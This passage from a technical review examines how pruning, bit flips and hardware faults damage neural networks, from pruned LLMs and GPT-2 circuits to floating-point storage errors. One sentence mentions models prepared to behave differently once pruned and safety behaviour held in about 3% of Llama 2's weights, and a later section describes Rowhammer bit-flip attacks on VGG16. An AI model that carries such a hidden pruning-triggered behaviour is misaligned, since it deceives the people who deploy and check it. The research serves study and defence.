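3. **The probabilities.** The softmax function turns each logit zᵢ into a probability, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Because the function is exponential, modest changes in the leading logits can greatly change the probabilities.
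4. **The next token.** The model picks a token using these probabilities and then reads it as part of its input, so one wrong choice affects all the later ones.

For the third step, they derive an approximation of how far the probabilities move:

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new probabilities q differ from the old ones p. The right side is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities change when the logits of likely tokens change by different amounts.

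A made-up vocabulary of three tokens, with T = 1, shows the effect:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Similarity to intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, intact | 20 | 19 | 10 | – |
| Logits, pruned | 19.4 | 19.6 | 10 | 0.9996 |
| Probabilities, intact | 73.1% | 26.9% | under 0.01% | – |
| Probabilities, pruned | 45.0% | 55.0% | under 0.01% | 0.86 |

The logits look almost unchanged, but token B has overtaken token A. The formula gives a divergence of 0.14, and the exact value is 0.16. If A's logit had started ten points above B's, the same change would have left A's probability above 99.9%, so the damage is concentrated where the top tokens were nearly tied.

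But softmax can't cause every failure, because it never changes the order of the tokens. A model that always picks the most likely token would make the same choice from the logits directly. Wen and colleagues' models chose tokens this way in the main test and still failed. In the example, B wins because the gap between two logits changed sign. This barely affects cosine similarity, which compares the whole list of logits, so the high similarity in the second step is partly a result of the measure.

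Multiple-choice tasks avoid most of this, because the model ranks the options only once, after reading a prompt that pruning has not altered. He et al. found that the option letters were usually not among the most likely tokens. Pruning changed the letters' probabilities less than those of the most likely tokens, and the top-ranked option often stayed the same.

Errors build up when a pruned model generates text. With eight attention layers removed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pruned model's outputs were much closer to the intact model's at the first token than at later ones. Both models start from the same prompt, but each then continues from its own output. As a rough illustration, if a pruned model had a 99% chance of getting each token acceptably right and could never recover from a mistake, it would produce an acceptable 200-token answer only 13% of the time.

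Data from Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, allow a rough check of this idea. They removed 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They then looked at problems that the intact model had solved in every attempt, and split them by the length of its original answers. If every token carried the same risk, the success rate on the longer half would equal the rate on the shorter half raised to the power of the ratio of the two lengths. The last column gives that prediction:

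| Model and test | Problems in each half | Shorter half: tokens, success | Longer half: tokens, success | Predicted for longer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HumanEval+ (code) | 60 | 137, 66.2% | 286, 47.9% | 42% |
| GLM, HumanEval+ (code) | 20 | 105, 88.7% | 217, 61.3% | 78% |
| Qwen, Minerva (maths) | 35 | 464, 95.9% | 898, 82.7% | 92% |
| GLM, Minerva (maths) | 8 | 283, 82.5% | 496, 58.6% | 71% |

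The longer half did worse each time, as the idea predicts. In three of the four cases, it did worse than a constant risk would imply. Either the risk grows as errors pile up, or problems with longer answers are harder for a pruned model in some other way. A measure of difficulty based on the intact model's accuracy would not show this, because that model had solved all of these problems every time.

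### Maths and code models that fail to stop

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed feed-forward neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths or code. They recorded how active each neuron was on the model's own subject and on unrelated text, namely questions about passages and everyday conversation. Each neuron's score was

S = (mean activation on subject − mean activation on other text) / standard deviation

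Selective removal took out the neurons with the lowest scores, the same share in every layer. The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K or HumanEval (a set of programming problems), and below it the share of outputs that failed to end properly or fell into repetition:

| Neurons removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 7B, correct | 94.5 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 68.7 | 57.9 |
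| Maths 7B, failed to end | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 16.9 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Maths 1.5B, correct | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 63.0 | 47.4 | 22.4 |
| Maths 1.5B, failed to end | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 28.1 | 58.5 |
| Code 7B, correct | 85.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 51.2 | 43.3 |
| Code 7B, failed to end | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Code 1.5B, correct | 62.8 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 38.4 | 32.9 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
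| Code 1.5B, failed to end | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 92.0 |

Siam and colleagues place the start of the steeper decline at 15 to 20% removal. That range is a fair summary of the four models together, but not of each one. The small code model loses 15 points at the first step, while the large maths model falls steeply only after 25% removal.

A language model ends its output by producing a special end token, which the pruned models often failed to do. Some finished their reasoning, gave a correct answer, then repeated symbols or phrases until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Others broke down before reaching an answer, and this became more common as Siam and colleagues removed more neurons. With 30% removed, the large maths model almost never produced the end token. Its accuracy was still 68.7% because the scoring accepted a correct answer whatever came after it,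 but it would have been close to zero if the scoring had also required the output to end properly.

Fine-tuning repaired much of this. At 30% removal, it raised the large maths model's accuracy to 80.6% and cut the failures to 22.8%. At 35% removal, the small code model improved from 6.7% to 31.1%, and its failures fell from 92% to 1.5%. The code model recovered its ability to stop more fully than its ability to write correct programs.

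Selective removal did better than random removal at every level, though Siam and colleagues tried only two random draws. They also tested reverse removal, which takes out the highest-scoring neurons first. The models were close to failure at 5% removal and had lost all accuracy on their subject by around 10%. Their performance on the unrelated text stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the removed neurons mattered mainly for maths or code.

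Siam and colleagues scored the two kinds of task differently, which weakens this last comparison. A maths answer had to be exactly right, but on unrelated text they measured how similar the pruned model's output was to the original model's. A model can lose a lot on the first measure while losing little on the second.

Other researchers found that safety behaviour in Llama 2 chat models depended on about 3% of the weights. A developer can also prepare a model so that it behaves differently once someone prunes it.

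### Lost ability and lost reliability

A model that fails a problem once may be unable to solve it, or may solve it less often. Song and Zheng tried to tell these cases apart by sampling many answers to each problem. They compared the success rate of a single try with coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of tries.

They tested GLM-4.7-Flash on programming problems from LiveCodeBench-v6. They took the problems that the intact model solved in at least 90% of tries and kept the half on which its answers were longest, which left only 14. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons cut the single-try success rate on these problems from 96.3% to 29.9%, but the pruned model still solved each one at least once in 512 tries.

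For these 14 problems, then, the pruned model could still write a working program, but much less reliably. One success in 512 tries is an easy standard to meet, however. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 512, and one that solves it once in a thousand still has a 40% chance. The average of 29.9% could therefore include some problems that the pruned model almost never solves. The model may also have a small chance of solving a problem that it failed in all 512 tries.

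The 14 problems are also an unusually favourable sample, because Song and Zheng chose ones that the intact model solved reliably. On their full set of 175 problems, pruning made many practically unsolvable. The same pruned model solved only 59.2% as many as the intact model, even with 512 tries each.

Song and Zheng also tested whether pruning lowers a model's success rate by the same factor on every problem. They removed 40% of the feed-forward neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave it 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. If the rate had fallen uniformly, the model would still have solved 92.1% of them at least once in 2,048 tries. It solved 63.3%, so pruning had lowered its success rate much more on some problems than on others.

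Removing half of the experts in each layer left coverage at about 100% of the original in both Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged over four tests. Narrowing the feed-forward blocks by half produced models of similar total size but left only 48.4% and 18.8% of the original coverage, respectively. One likely reason is that each token still passes through the same number of full-width experts when whole experts are removed, while narrowing shrinks every expert.

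Coverage is weaker evidence for maths than for code. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 2,048 tries about 87% of the time. Pruned models don't guess uniformly, and some of the worst damaged never found a correct answer, but a single success is still little evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. Luck is much less likely to produce a program that passes a set of tests.

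Wen and colleagues found the same split between reliability and ability with far fewer tries. Pruning Qwen3-8B lowered the accuracy of its top answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

If a pruned model can still solve a problem but does so less reliably, it needs more attempts to produce a correct answer. On the 14 programming problems, the pruned GLM model succeeded less often and wrote longer answers, so it generated nearly 14 times as many tokens for each correct program. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. With three quarters of its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found a correct answer at least once for 96.7% of the AIME problems, but its most frequent answer was correct for only 66.7%, compared with 90.0% for the intact model.

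## GPT-2 after pruning: damage that perplexity ranks wrongly

A failed task shows that pruning has damaged a model, but it rarely shows which part has stopped working. Researchers can look for that part in GPT-2 small, because they know in some detail how it completes one kind of sentence. Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned the model in twelve ways and then examined the attention heads it uses to complete such sentences.

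### How GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which work in three steps:

1. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
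3. Three Name Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two Negative Name Movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which may limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. Eight Backup Name Movers do little until the three main Name Movers fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

The researchers disabled a head by replacing its output with an average over similar sentences with unrelated names. Zeroing the output instead gave noisier results. Later parts of the model may rely on the average, much as Llama-7B relies on its massive activation. Pruning a head zeroes its whole output, including this average.

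The preference for "Mary" is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so this difference splits into one contribution per component:

contribution of head h ≈ oₕ · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

Here oₕ is what the head adds to the residual stream at the last position, the two u vectors are the final matrix's weights for the two names, and s is the scale of the last normalisation. This method, direct logit attribution, counts only a head's direct contribution to the output. By this measure, the S-inhibition heads contribute 0.38 to an average difference of 2.94, although the Name Movers depend on them to select the right name.

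Accuracy here is the share of sentences on which the model ranks "Mary" above "John", so guessing would score 50%. The intact model scored 94.8% in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's study and 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its version of the task. Accuracies can therefore be compared only within a study.

### Twelve pruned models

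Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30, 50 or 70% of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons, without retraining. They selected which ones to remove at random or by size, meaning the overall magnitude of a head's query weights or a neuron's incoming weights. Each cell gives accuracy on the names, then perplexity on a set of simple stories. The intact model's perplexity was 11.5.

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
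|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 51.4%; 23.4 | 45.7%; 41.2 | 47.9%; 83.8 |
| Random heads | 36.4%; 140.1 | 31.0%; 140.7 | 41.6%; 538 |
| Smallest neurons | 17.7%; 74.6 | 33.7%; 262 | 42.2%; 18,934 |
| Random neurons | 35.6%; 102.1 | 38.2%; 300 | 47.9%; 1,126 |

Two of these models fail in quite different ways. The next table converts their reported percentages into logits, and "everything else" is whatever remains of the total:

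| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Smallest 50% of heads removed | Smallest 30% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | +3.58 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Negative Name Movers | −2.09 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Backup Name Movers | +0.43 | 0 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Everything else | +0.65 | −0.17 | −1.43 |
| Total | +2.94 | −0.20 | −2.48 |

Removing the half of the heads with the smallest query weights deletes the mechanism, because those heads include the late ones that write the answer, along with their backups. A deleted head spreads its attention evenly, so in a 15-token sentence containing "John" twice it gives 0.067 (1/15) to "Mary" and 0.133 (2/15) to "John". Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that the rest of the model still favours "Mary" on most sentences, but it does so on only 45.7%, which is close to guessing.

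Removing 30% of the neurons leaves all 26 heads in place, because neuron pruning removes no heads. But the Name Movers now attend to the wrong name. One gives 0.65 of its attention to "John" and 0.05 to "Mary", and another gives 0.60 and 0.12. They still copy the name they attend to, so they now push the model towards "John". The Negative Name Movers' contribution has also flipped, from negative to positive. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count this as further harm, but a positive contribution favours "Mary", so the flip slightly reduces the error.

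The reversed heads account for less than half of the pruned model's total of −2.48. The four classes in the table add up to −1.05, and the other −1.43 comes from elsewhere in the model. In the intact model, the same four classes supplied 2.29 of the total of 2.94.

Wang and colleagues had shown that intact heads can give reversed answers. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. Pruning could reverse the answer without creating a swapped signal like this. "John" occurs twice, so a model that has only stopped detecting the repetition may favour it. This would help explain why eleven of the twelve pruned models preferred "John" on average, but it would not by itself explain why one of them preferred it so strongly.

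### Which neurons did they remove?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka give contradictory accounts of which neurons they removed. In their method section, they write that they removed the lowest-scoring neurons. But they explain the reversal by saying that magnitude pruning removes the largest ones, which hold the information about names and positions that the heads need.

The perplexities support the method section's description. At 30% pruning, removing neurons by size gave a perplexity of 74.6, while removing them at random gave 102.1. Removing the largest neurons would probably have done more harm than removing random ones. If the method section is right, the proposed explanation fails, because the large neurons were still there.

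The location of the removed neurons may explain the reversal better. As with the heads, only removal by size could take more from some layers than from others. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each block, so a global cut of 30% could empty three blocks and more than half of another. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task after losing any one feed-forward block except the first. In the much larger GPT-2 XL, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) kept 5,851 of the first block's 6,400 neurons for this task, more than in any other block.

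Another measurement by Faumi and Sumanathilaka points to the early layers. They used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the intact model to rebuild its activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder's relative error in layer 1 was 0.44 on the intact model and 0.69 after random neuron removal, but 156 after removal by size. Counting the neurons removed from each layer would show whether most came from the first blocks, and removing the smallest 30% within each layer would test whether that imbalance matters.

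### What perplexity missed

Perplexity ranks the model with the reversed heads (74.6) as less damaged than the one that lost a random 30% of its heads (140.1). But the model with the reversed heads scores 17.7% on the names, compared with 36.4% for the one with random losses.

The second model's result depends on which heads were drawn, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka used one seed. Removing 30% of the heads at random has about a one-in-three chance of leaving all three Name Movers in place. Perplexity was almost the same with 30% and 50% of heads removed at random, which suggests that the particular heads mattered more than their number. But perplexity also ranks a model pruned without any random draw below the reversed one. Removing the smallest 70% of heads left that model with a perplexity of 83.8 and an accuracy of 47.9%.

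The ordering was the same on a second task. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The intact model did so 94.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0.2% without the smallest 30% of neurons and to 49.9% without a random 30% of heads. Feed-forward blocks perform most of the computation for this task, so here removing neurons damages that computation directly.

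Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between perplexity and errors on the names is only about 0.06. The correlation is low partly because the task is a two-way choice, so even a useless model scores about 50%. The model with a perplexity of 18,934 can hardly predict text, yet it scores 42.2%. The model that scores 17.7% can still tell the names apart, since reversing all its answers would give 82.3%.

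Faumi and Sumanathilaka also argue that accuracy hides the reversal, but 17.7% is the lowest of the twelve scores, so anyone who ran this test would have noticed the problem. However, accuracy doesn't reveal the cause, and a general benchmark might not include the test.

The study still shows that lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular task, even among pruned versions of the same model, and that a mechanism can stop working with all its heads in place. Testing the stronger claim, that the type of component matters more than the share removed, would require more random draws, a ranking within each layer, and larger models. GPT-2 small has only 117 million weights, and larger models may have more backups. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning could reverse a safety mechanism, but they acknowledge that this is an extrapolation because GPT-2 has no safety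 training.

### Sparse autoencoders on a pruned Gemma model

Researchers have not mapped most of what larger models do head by head, so they often study features instead. A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as words that start with S.

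Gupte and colleagues trained autoencoders on the intact Gemma 2 2B and applied them, unchanged, to versions of the model with half the weights removed. For one measure, which averages over all features, they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and scored how well the model still predicted text, where 1 is perfect and 0 is as bad as zeroing the layer.

Two other measures test selected features. For bias removal, a classifier learns professions from data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The score is the fraction of the gap between this classifier and an unbiased one that closes when the experimenter zeroes the gender features. Targeted removal zeroes the features for one class, such as book reviews, and compares the drop in performance on that class with the average drop on the others. If performance drops 30 points on book reviews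 and 5 and 1 points on two other classes, the score is 30 − 3 = 27 points, or 0.27.

In the middle layers (9 to 17), the results were:

| Measure | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions after reconstruction | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Bias removal | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Targeted removal | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Removing weights by magnitude, without considering the size of their inputs, lowered the averaged score by less than 3%, but it lowered the bias-removal score by 57% and the targeted-removal score by 79%. Someone who checked only the averaged score could keep using features that no longer worked as intended.

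Gupte and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that magnitude pruning did worst on every measure in every layer. The magnitude-pruned model beat the other two, and even the intact model, on targeted removal in the first three layers. It did the same on bias removal in layers 22 and 23. Scores for single layers are evidently noisy, but the averages for the middle layers show a clear gap.

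The high averaged score may also be a poor measure of how well the pruned model works. The test probably compares the pruned model with and without the reconstruction. If so, a score near 1 shows only that the autoencoder can reproduce whatever the pruned model does. Gupte and colleagues call all three of their pruned models functional, but they report perplexities only for Wanda and SparseGPT. Borobia and colleagues tested a magnitude-pruned model with a perplexity of 303,290. If Gupte and colleagues' magnitude-pruned model was anywhere near as bad, its perplexity would have made the damage obvious, unlike in GPT-2.

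A collapse on these tests means either that the model has lost the features or that the old autoencoder no longer fits the activations. Borobia and colleagues investigated this by training new autoencoders on pruned models and matching their features to those of the intact model. In Gemma 2 2B at 30% sparsity, they matched 79% of features after Wanda pruning and 21% after magnitude pruning.

These figures are hard to interpret because two autoencoders trained on the same intact model from different random starts shared at most 4% of their features. A match of 79% is therefore probably due in large part to a common starting point. The same problem could explain Borobia and colleagues' most surprising result, that rarely active features survive best. In Gemma 3 1B, with 30% of weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most active fifth.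 A feature that rarely activates gets little training, so it may stay close to where it started. Borobia and colleagues also zeroed individual features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Surviving features mattered no more than the others, with differences of at most 1.2%.

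## Stored weights with bit errors, and the effect of setting them to zero

Every test so far removed weights or whole parts of a network. An error in storage or memory usually changes one bit of a weight, and the network keeps using the wrong number. The harm depends mostly on which bit changes and on the number format.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The standard 16-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f. The value of the weight is

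w = (−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + f/1024)

The exponent sets the size of the number to within a factor of two, and the fraction sets the value within that range. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017), a paper from the storage manufacturer Western Digital, gives the example of a weight stored as 0 01101 0101010101. The exponent is 13 and the fraction is 341, so the weight is 2⁻² × 1.333, or about 0.33. If the first exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 29 and the weight becomes 2¹⁴ × 1.333, which is 21,840.

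The flip adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Zeroing the weight would change it by only 0.33, so the error from the flip is 65,535 times as large. Most of the other bits do far less:

| Bit that flips | New value | Size of change (zeroing = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.333 | 2 |
| Exponent, first bit (0 → 1) | 21,840 | 65,535 |
| Exponent, second bit (1 → 0) | 0.0013 | 0.996 |
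| Exponent, third bit (1 → 0) | 0.021 | 0.94 |
| Exponent, fourth bit (0 → 1) | 1.333 | 3 |
| Exponent, fifth bit (1 → 0) | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Fraction, first bit (0 → 1) | 0.458 | 0.38 |
| Fraction, last bit (1 → 0) | 0.333 | 0.0007 |

Only three of the sixteen possible flips change this weight by more than zeroing would. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent always shrinks a weight, so it can't change the weight by more than zeroing does.

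The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight below 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network, so flipping that bit almost always increases the weight's magnitude. For a weight between 1 and 2, the flip raises the exponent to 31, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN (not a number).

If each bit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, a network with 330,000 weights would have about 330 weights 65,536 times too large. Qin and colleagues conclude that networks stored this way have hardly any tolerance for errors.

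### Storing weights in a bounded format

Qin and colleagues wanted to know whether a storage device could do without error correction, which adds 10 to 20% to the space the data take up. For their tests, they replaced floating point with a format that can't produce huge numbers. They divided the range between the smallest and largest weights into 65,536 equal steps and stored each weight's step number in 16 bits.

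Flipping the first bit moves a weight by half the range, flipping the second moves it by a quarter, and so on. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the worst single flip turns 0.33 into −0.67, an error three times as large as zeroing would cause, and turns 0.01 into −0.99, an error 100 times as large.

They trained small networks, flipped every stored bit independently with the same probability (the bit error rate), and measured accuracy without retraining. For each error rate they made 40 damaged copies of the network and averaged the results. A network that recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST scored as follows:

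| Bit error rate | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 92.2% |

The spread between the 40 copies grew sharply with the error rate, so the mean says less and less about any one copy.

For each network, Qin and colleagues report the highest error rate at which it keeps, on average, 95% of its original accuracy. That rate was 0.012 for the MNIST network, 0.00002 for a network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and 0.000001 for one that distinguishes cats from dogs in larger pictures.

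The CIFAR-10 network has about 2.8 million weights, and the MNIST network has 330,000. The CIFAR-10 network could tolerate only about 900 flipped bits, while the MNIST network could tolerate about 63,000. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to more sophisticated models and data. The storage format may also contribute, because a few large weights widen the range used for all the weights, so a flipped bit changes a typical small weight by more relative to its size.

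### Zeroing the damaged weights

The same researchers then tried a repair they call weight nulling. Fifteen bits hold the weight, and the sixteenth is a check bit, which the computer sets so that the number of ones among all 16 bits is even. If one bit flips, the number of ones becomes odd, but the computer can't determine which bit is wrong, so it sets the whole weight to zero.

The check covers all 16 bits, including the check bit itself, so a flip in the check bit makes the computer zero a correct weight. The computer also zeroes weights in which only the last bit was wrong, although such an error hardly matters.

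Zeroing is still a good choice for small weights. In the bounded format, flipping a randomly chosen bit in a weight causes a mean squared change of R²/48, where R is the width of the range. Zeroing causes a squared change equal to the weight's own square. By this measure, zeroing does less damage on average than a flip to any weight smaller in magnitude than about R/7, since √48 is about 7. Most trained weights are far smaller than that. If the weights were spread evenly across the range, zeroing would do more damage on average than leaving the flipped bits in place.

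The chance that the computer zeroes a given weight is the chance that an odd number of its 16 bits flip. At a bit error rate of p, this is

P(zeroed) = (1 − (1 − 2p)¹⁶) / 2

Two flips in the same weight cancel in the check and go unnoticed. Any one flip escapes if an odd number of the other 15 bits also flip, which has a probability of about 15p when errors are rare. Nulling therefore cuts the rate of flips that reach the network from p to about 15p². The table gives the error rates that Qin and colleagues found, followed by two columns calculated from these formulas. In the network that judges film reviews, they damaged one layer at a time:

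| Network | Tolerated rate, no check bit | Tolerated rate, with nulling | Weights zeroed at the higher rate | Undetected flips per bit at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.012 | 0.021 | 24.8% | 0.0050 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.000015 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 0.4% | 0.0000009 |
| Film reviews, recurrent layer | 0.012 | 0.015 | 19.3% | 0.0028 |
| Film reviews, word-list layer | 0.012 | 0.023 | 26.5% | 0.0058 |

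The MNIST network thus kept 95% of its accuracy with a random quarter of its weights set to zero and another 4% containing bit flips that the check had missed. The missed flips alone explain little of the loss, because they occur at a rate of 0.005, and the network still scored 99.1% at that rate without zeroing. Most of the loss must come from the zeroed weights, so for this network the experiment is close to an ordinary random-removal test.

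The CIFAR-10 network gained far more from nulling, a factor of 50, but its limit seems to have a different cause. At the higher error rate, the undetected flips reach three quarters of the rate that this network could tolerate without any check bit, and over nine tenths for the cats-and-dogs network. These flips can therefore account for most of the lost accuracy in both networks. The CIFAR-10 network might do well with far more than 1.6% of its weights set to zero if a better check caught the double flips.

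These results also assume that bits fail independently. If neighbouring bits tended to fail in pairs, more errors would get past the check.

Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018), in *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, trace the zeroing of damaged values to Minerva, a 2016 chip design whose designers called it word masking. Salami and colleagues improved on it for hardware that can identify which bits are wrong. In the format they used, small positive numbers begin with a run of zeros and small negative ones with a run of ones. The correct value of a damaged bit therefore probably matches the sign bit, so the chip copies the sign bit into its place. If the sign bit itself is damaged, the chip copies the bit next to it, which had the same value 99.9% of the time. The chip zeroes the whole value only when both are damaged. In simulations with MNIST, this gave an error rate 44% lower than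 zeroing every damaged value. A single check bit isn't enough for this repair because it doesn't show which bit is wrong.

### One flip in a 32-bit network

Flipping a single bit can seriously harm a network, and many of its weights contain such a bit. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) tested 19 image classifiers that stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the first of this format's eight exponent bits multiplies a weight below 2 in magnitude by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

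They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could cost the network more than 10% of its accuracy. In eight MNIST networks they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. That would have taken about 942 days for their largest network, so they took shortcuts with the others. For the networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they flipped only the first exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights. Some of the results were:

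| Network | Weights | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| The same, with layers twice as wide | 85,670 | 50.0% |
| The same, with PReLU instead of ReLU | 21,843 | 99.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 42.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 26 million | 47.8% |

In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40 and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The figure is close to half because about half the weights are positive and these networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero. An enormous positive weight outweighs everything else, but an enormous negative one usually makes its neuron output zero, and a network can generally do without one neuron. The remaining network used PReLU, a variant that lets negative sums through, so huge negative weights did as much damage as positive ones.

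*Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, 2020) contrasts this result with pruning, which can remove 60 to 90% of a network's weights without hurting accuracy. The 60% figure comes from Le Cun and colleagues and depended on retraining. If 90% of a network's weights could be removed and half were vulnerable, at least 40% would be both removable and vulnerable. These properties are compatible. A weight of 0.001 may contribute almost nothing, but flipping its first exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵.

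Hong and colleagues' data also contain a test of zeroing. For five of the networks, they counted harmful flips by direction, and no flip from 1 to 0 reduced accuracy by more than 10%. In the 32-bit format, the second exponent bit is 1 for nearly every weight, and changing it to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, which practically deletes it. So none of these five networks, the largest with 2.5 million weights, seems to have a weight like the one whose removal broke Llama-7B.

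A random flip in a vulnerable weight is harmful only if it hits the right bit. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimate that 1.3% of random flips would be harmful, which is the 42.1% share of vulnerable weights divided by the 32 bits in each weight. At that rate, about 52 random flips give an even chance of at least one harmful flip.

An attacker can cause such flips on purpose with Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row flip. Hong and colleagues simulated this attack on VGG16, using records of flips from 12 real memory setups. The attacker could not control which bits flipped. An attempt succeeded if the model lost more than 10% of its accuracy. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attempts per setup succeeded, and only 6 of all 300 attempts crashed the program. The number of successes ranged from 24 on the weakest memory to one on another,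 where a single flip removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy.

The number format explains much of the contrast with Qin and colleagues' MNIST network, which survived tens of thousands of bit flips. When Hong and colleagues converted one of their own MNIST networks to 8-bit integers, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero. Capping activations also reduced the vulnerable share. In AlexNet on ImageNet, a cap of 6 cut it from 47.3% to 2.8% but lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap to the largest activation that normally occurs there left 5.3% of weights vulnerable and accuracy unchanged.

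### Hardware faults that read as zero

In some hardware, a fault causes weights to be read as zero. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, describe chips that keep weights in small memories beside each processing unit. When a unit can't reach its memory, it reads 0 in place of the weight. Duddu et al. simulate this by multiplying the weights by a random mask, exactly as in random pruning, so the stress test models the fault directly.

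They compared two networks of the same design. They had trained one of them with regularization, here a penalty that discourages large weights. The penalty made a large difference to accuracy under faults:

| What reads as zero | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights in fully connected layers | 54.5% | 84.8% |
| 50% of convolutional filters | 51.4% | 79.9% |
| 60% of neurons | 69.1% | 93.5% |

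Duddu and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the network rely more evenly on its weights, so that others can compensate when some fail. The weights varied much less in the penalised network, with a standard deviation of 0.05 against 0.45, but a comparison of two networks can't establish the cause.

A random mask picks each weight separately, so it scatters the zeros more than the real fault does. Duddu and colleagues explain that the chip reuses each processing unit for many neurons, so one broken unit can zero values in several layers at once. Removing all the weights that share a unit together would be closer to the real fault.

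### A stuck weight and a stuck bit

Engineers use the term "stuck-at fault" for two kinds of permanent defect. *FTT-NAS* (Ning, Ge and colleagues, 2020) describes both for resistive memory, which stores numbers as the electrical resistance of its cells. If a single cell holds a whole weight, sticking at high resistance sets the weight to zero, while sticking at low resistance sets it to the largest magnitude the format allows, with its sign unchanged. If each cell holds one bit, a stuck cell fixes only that bit at 0 or 1.

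Suppose that an 8-bit format stores the magnitude 20 as 00010100, with the sign kept separately:

| Fault | Value read | Change |
|---|---|---|
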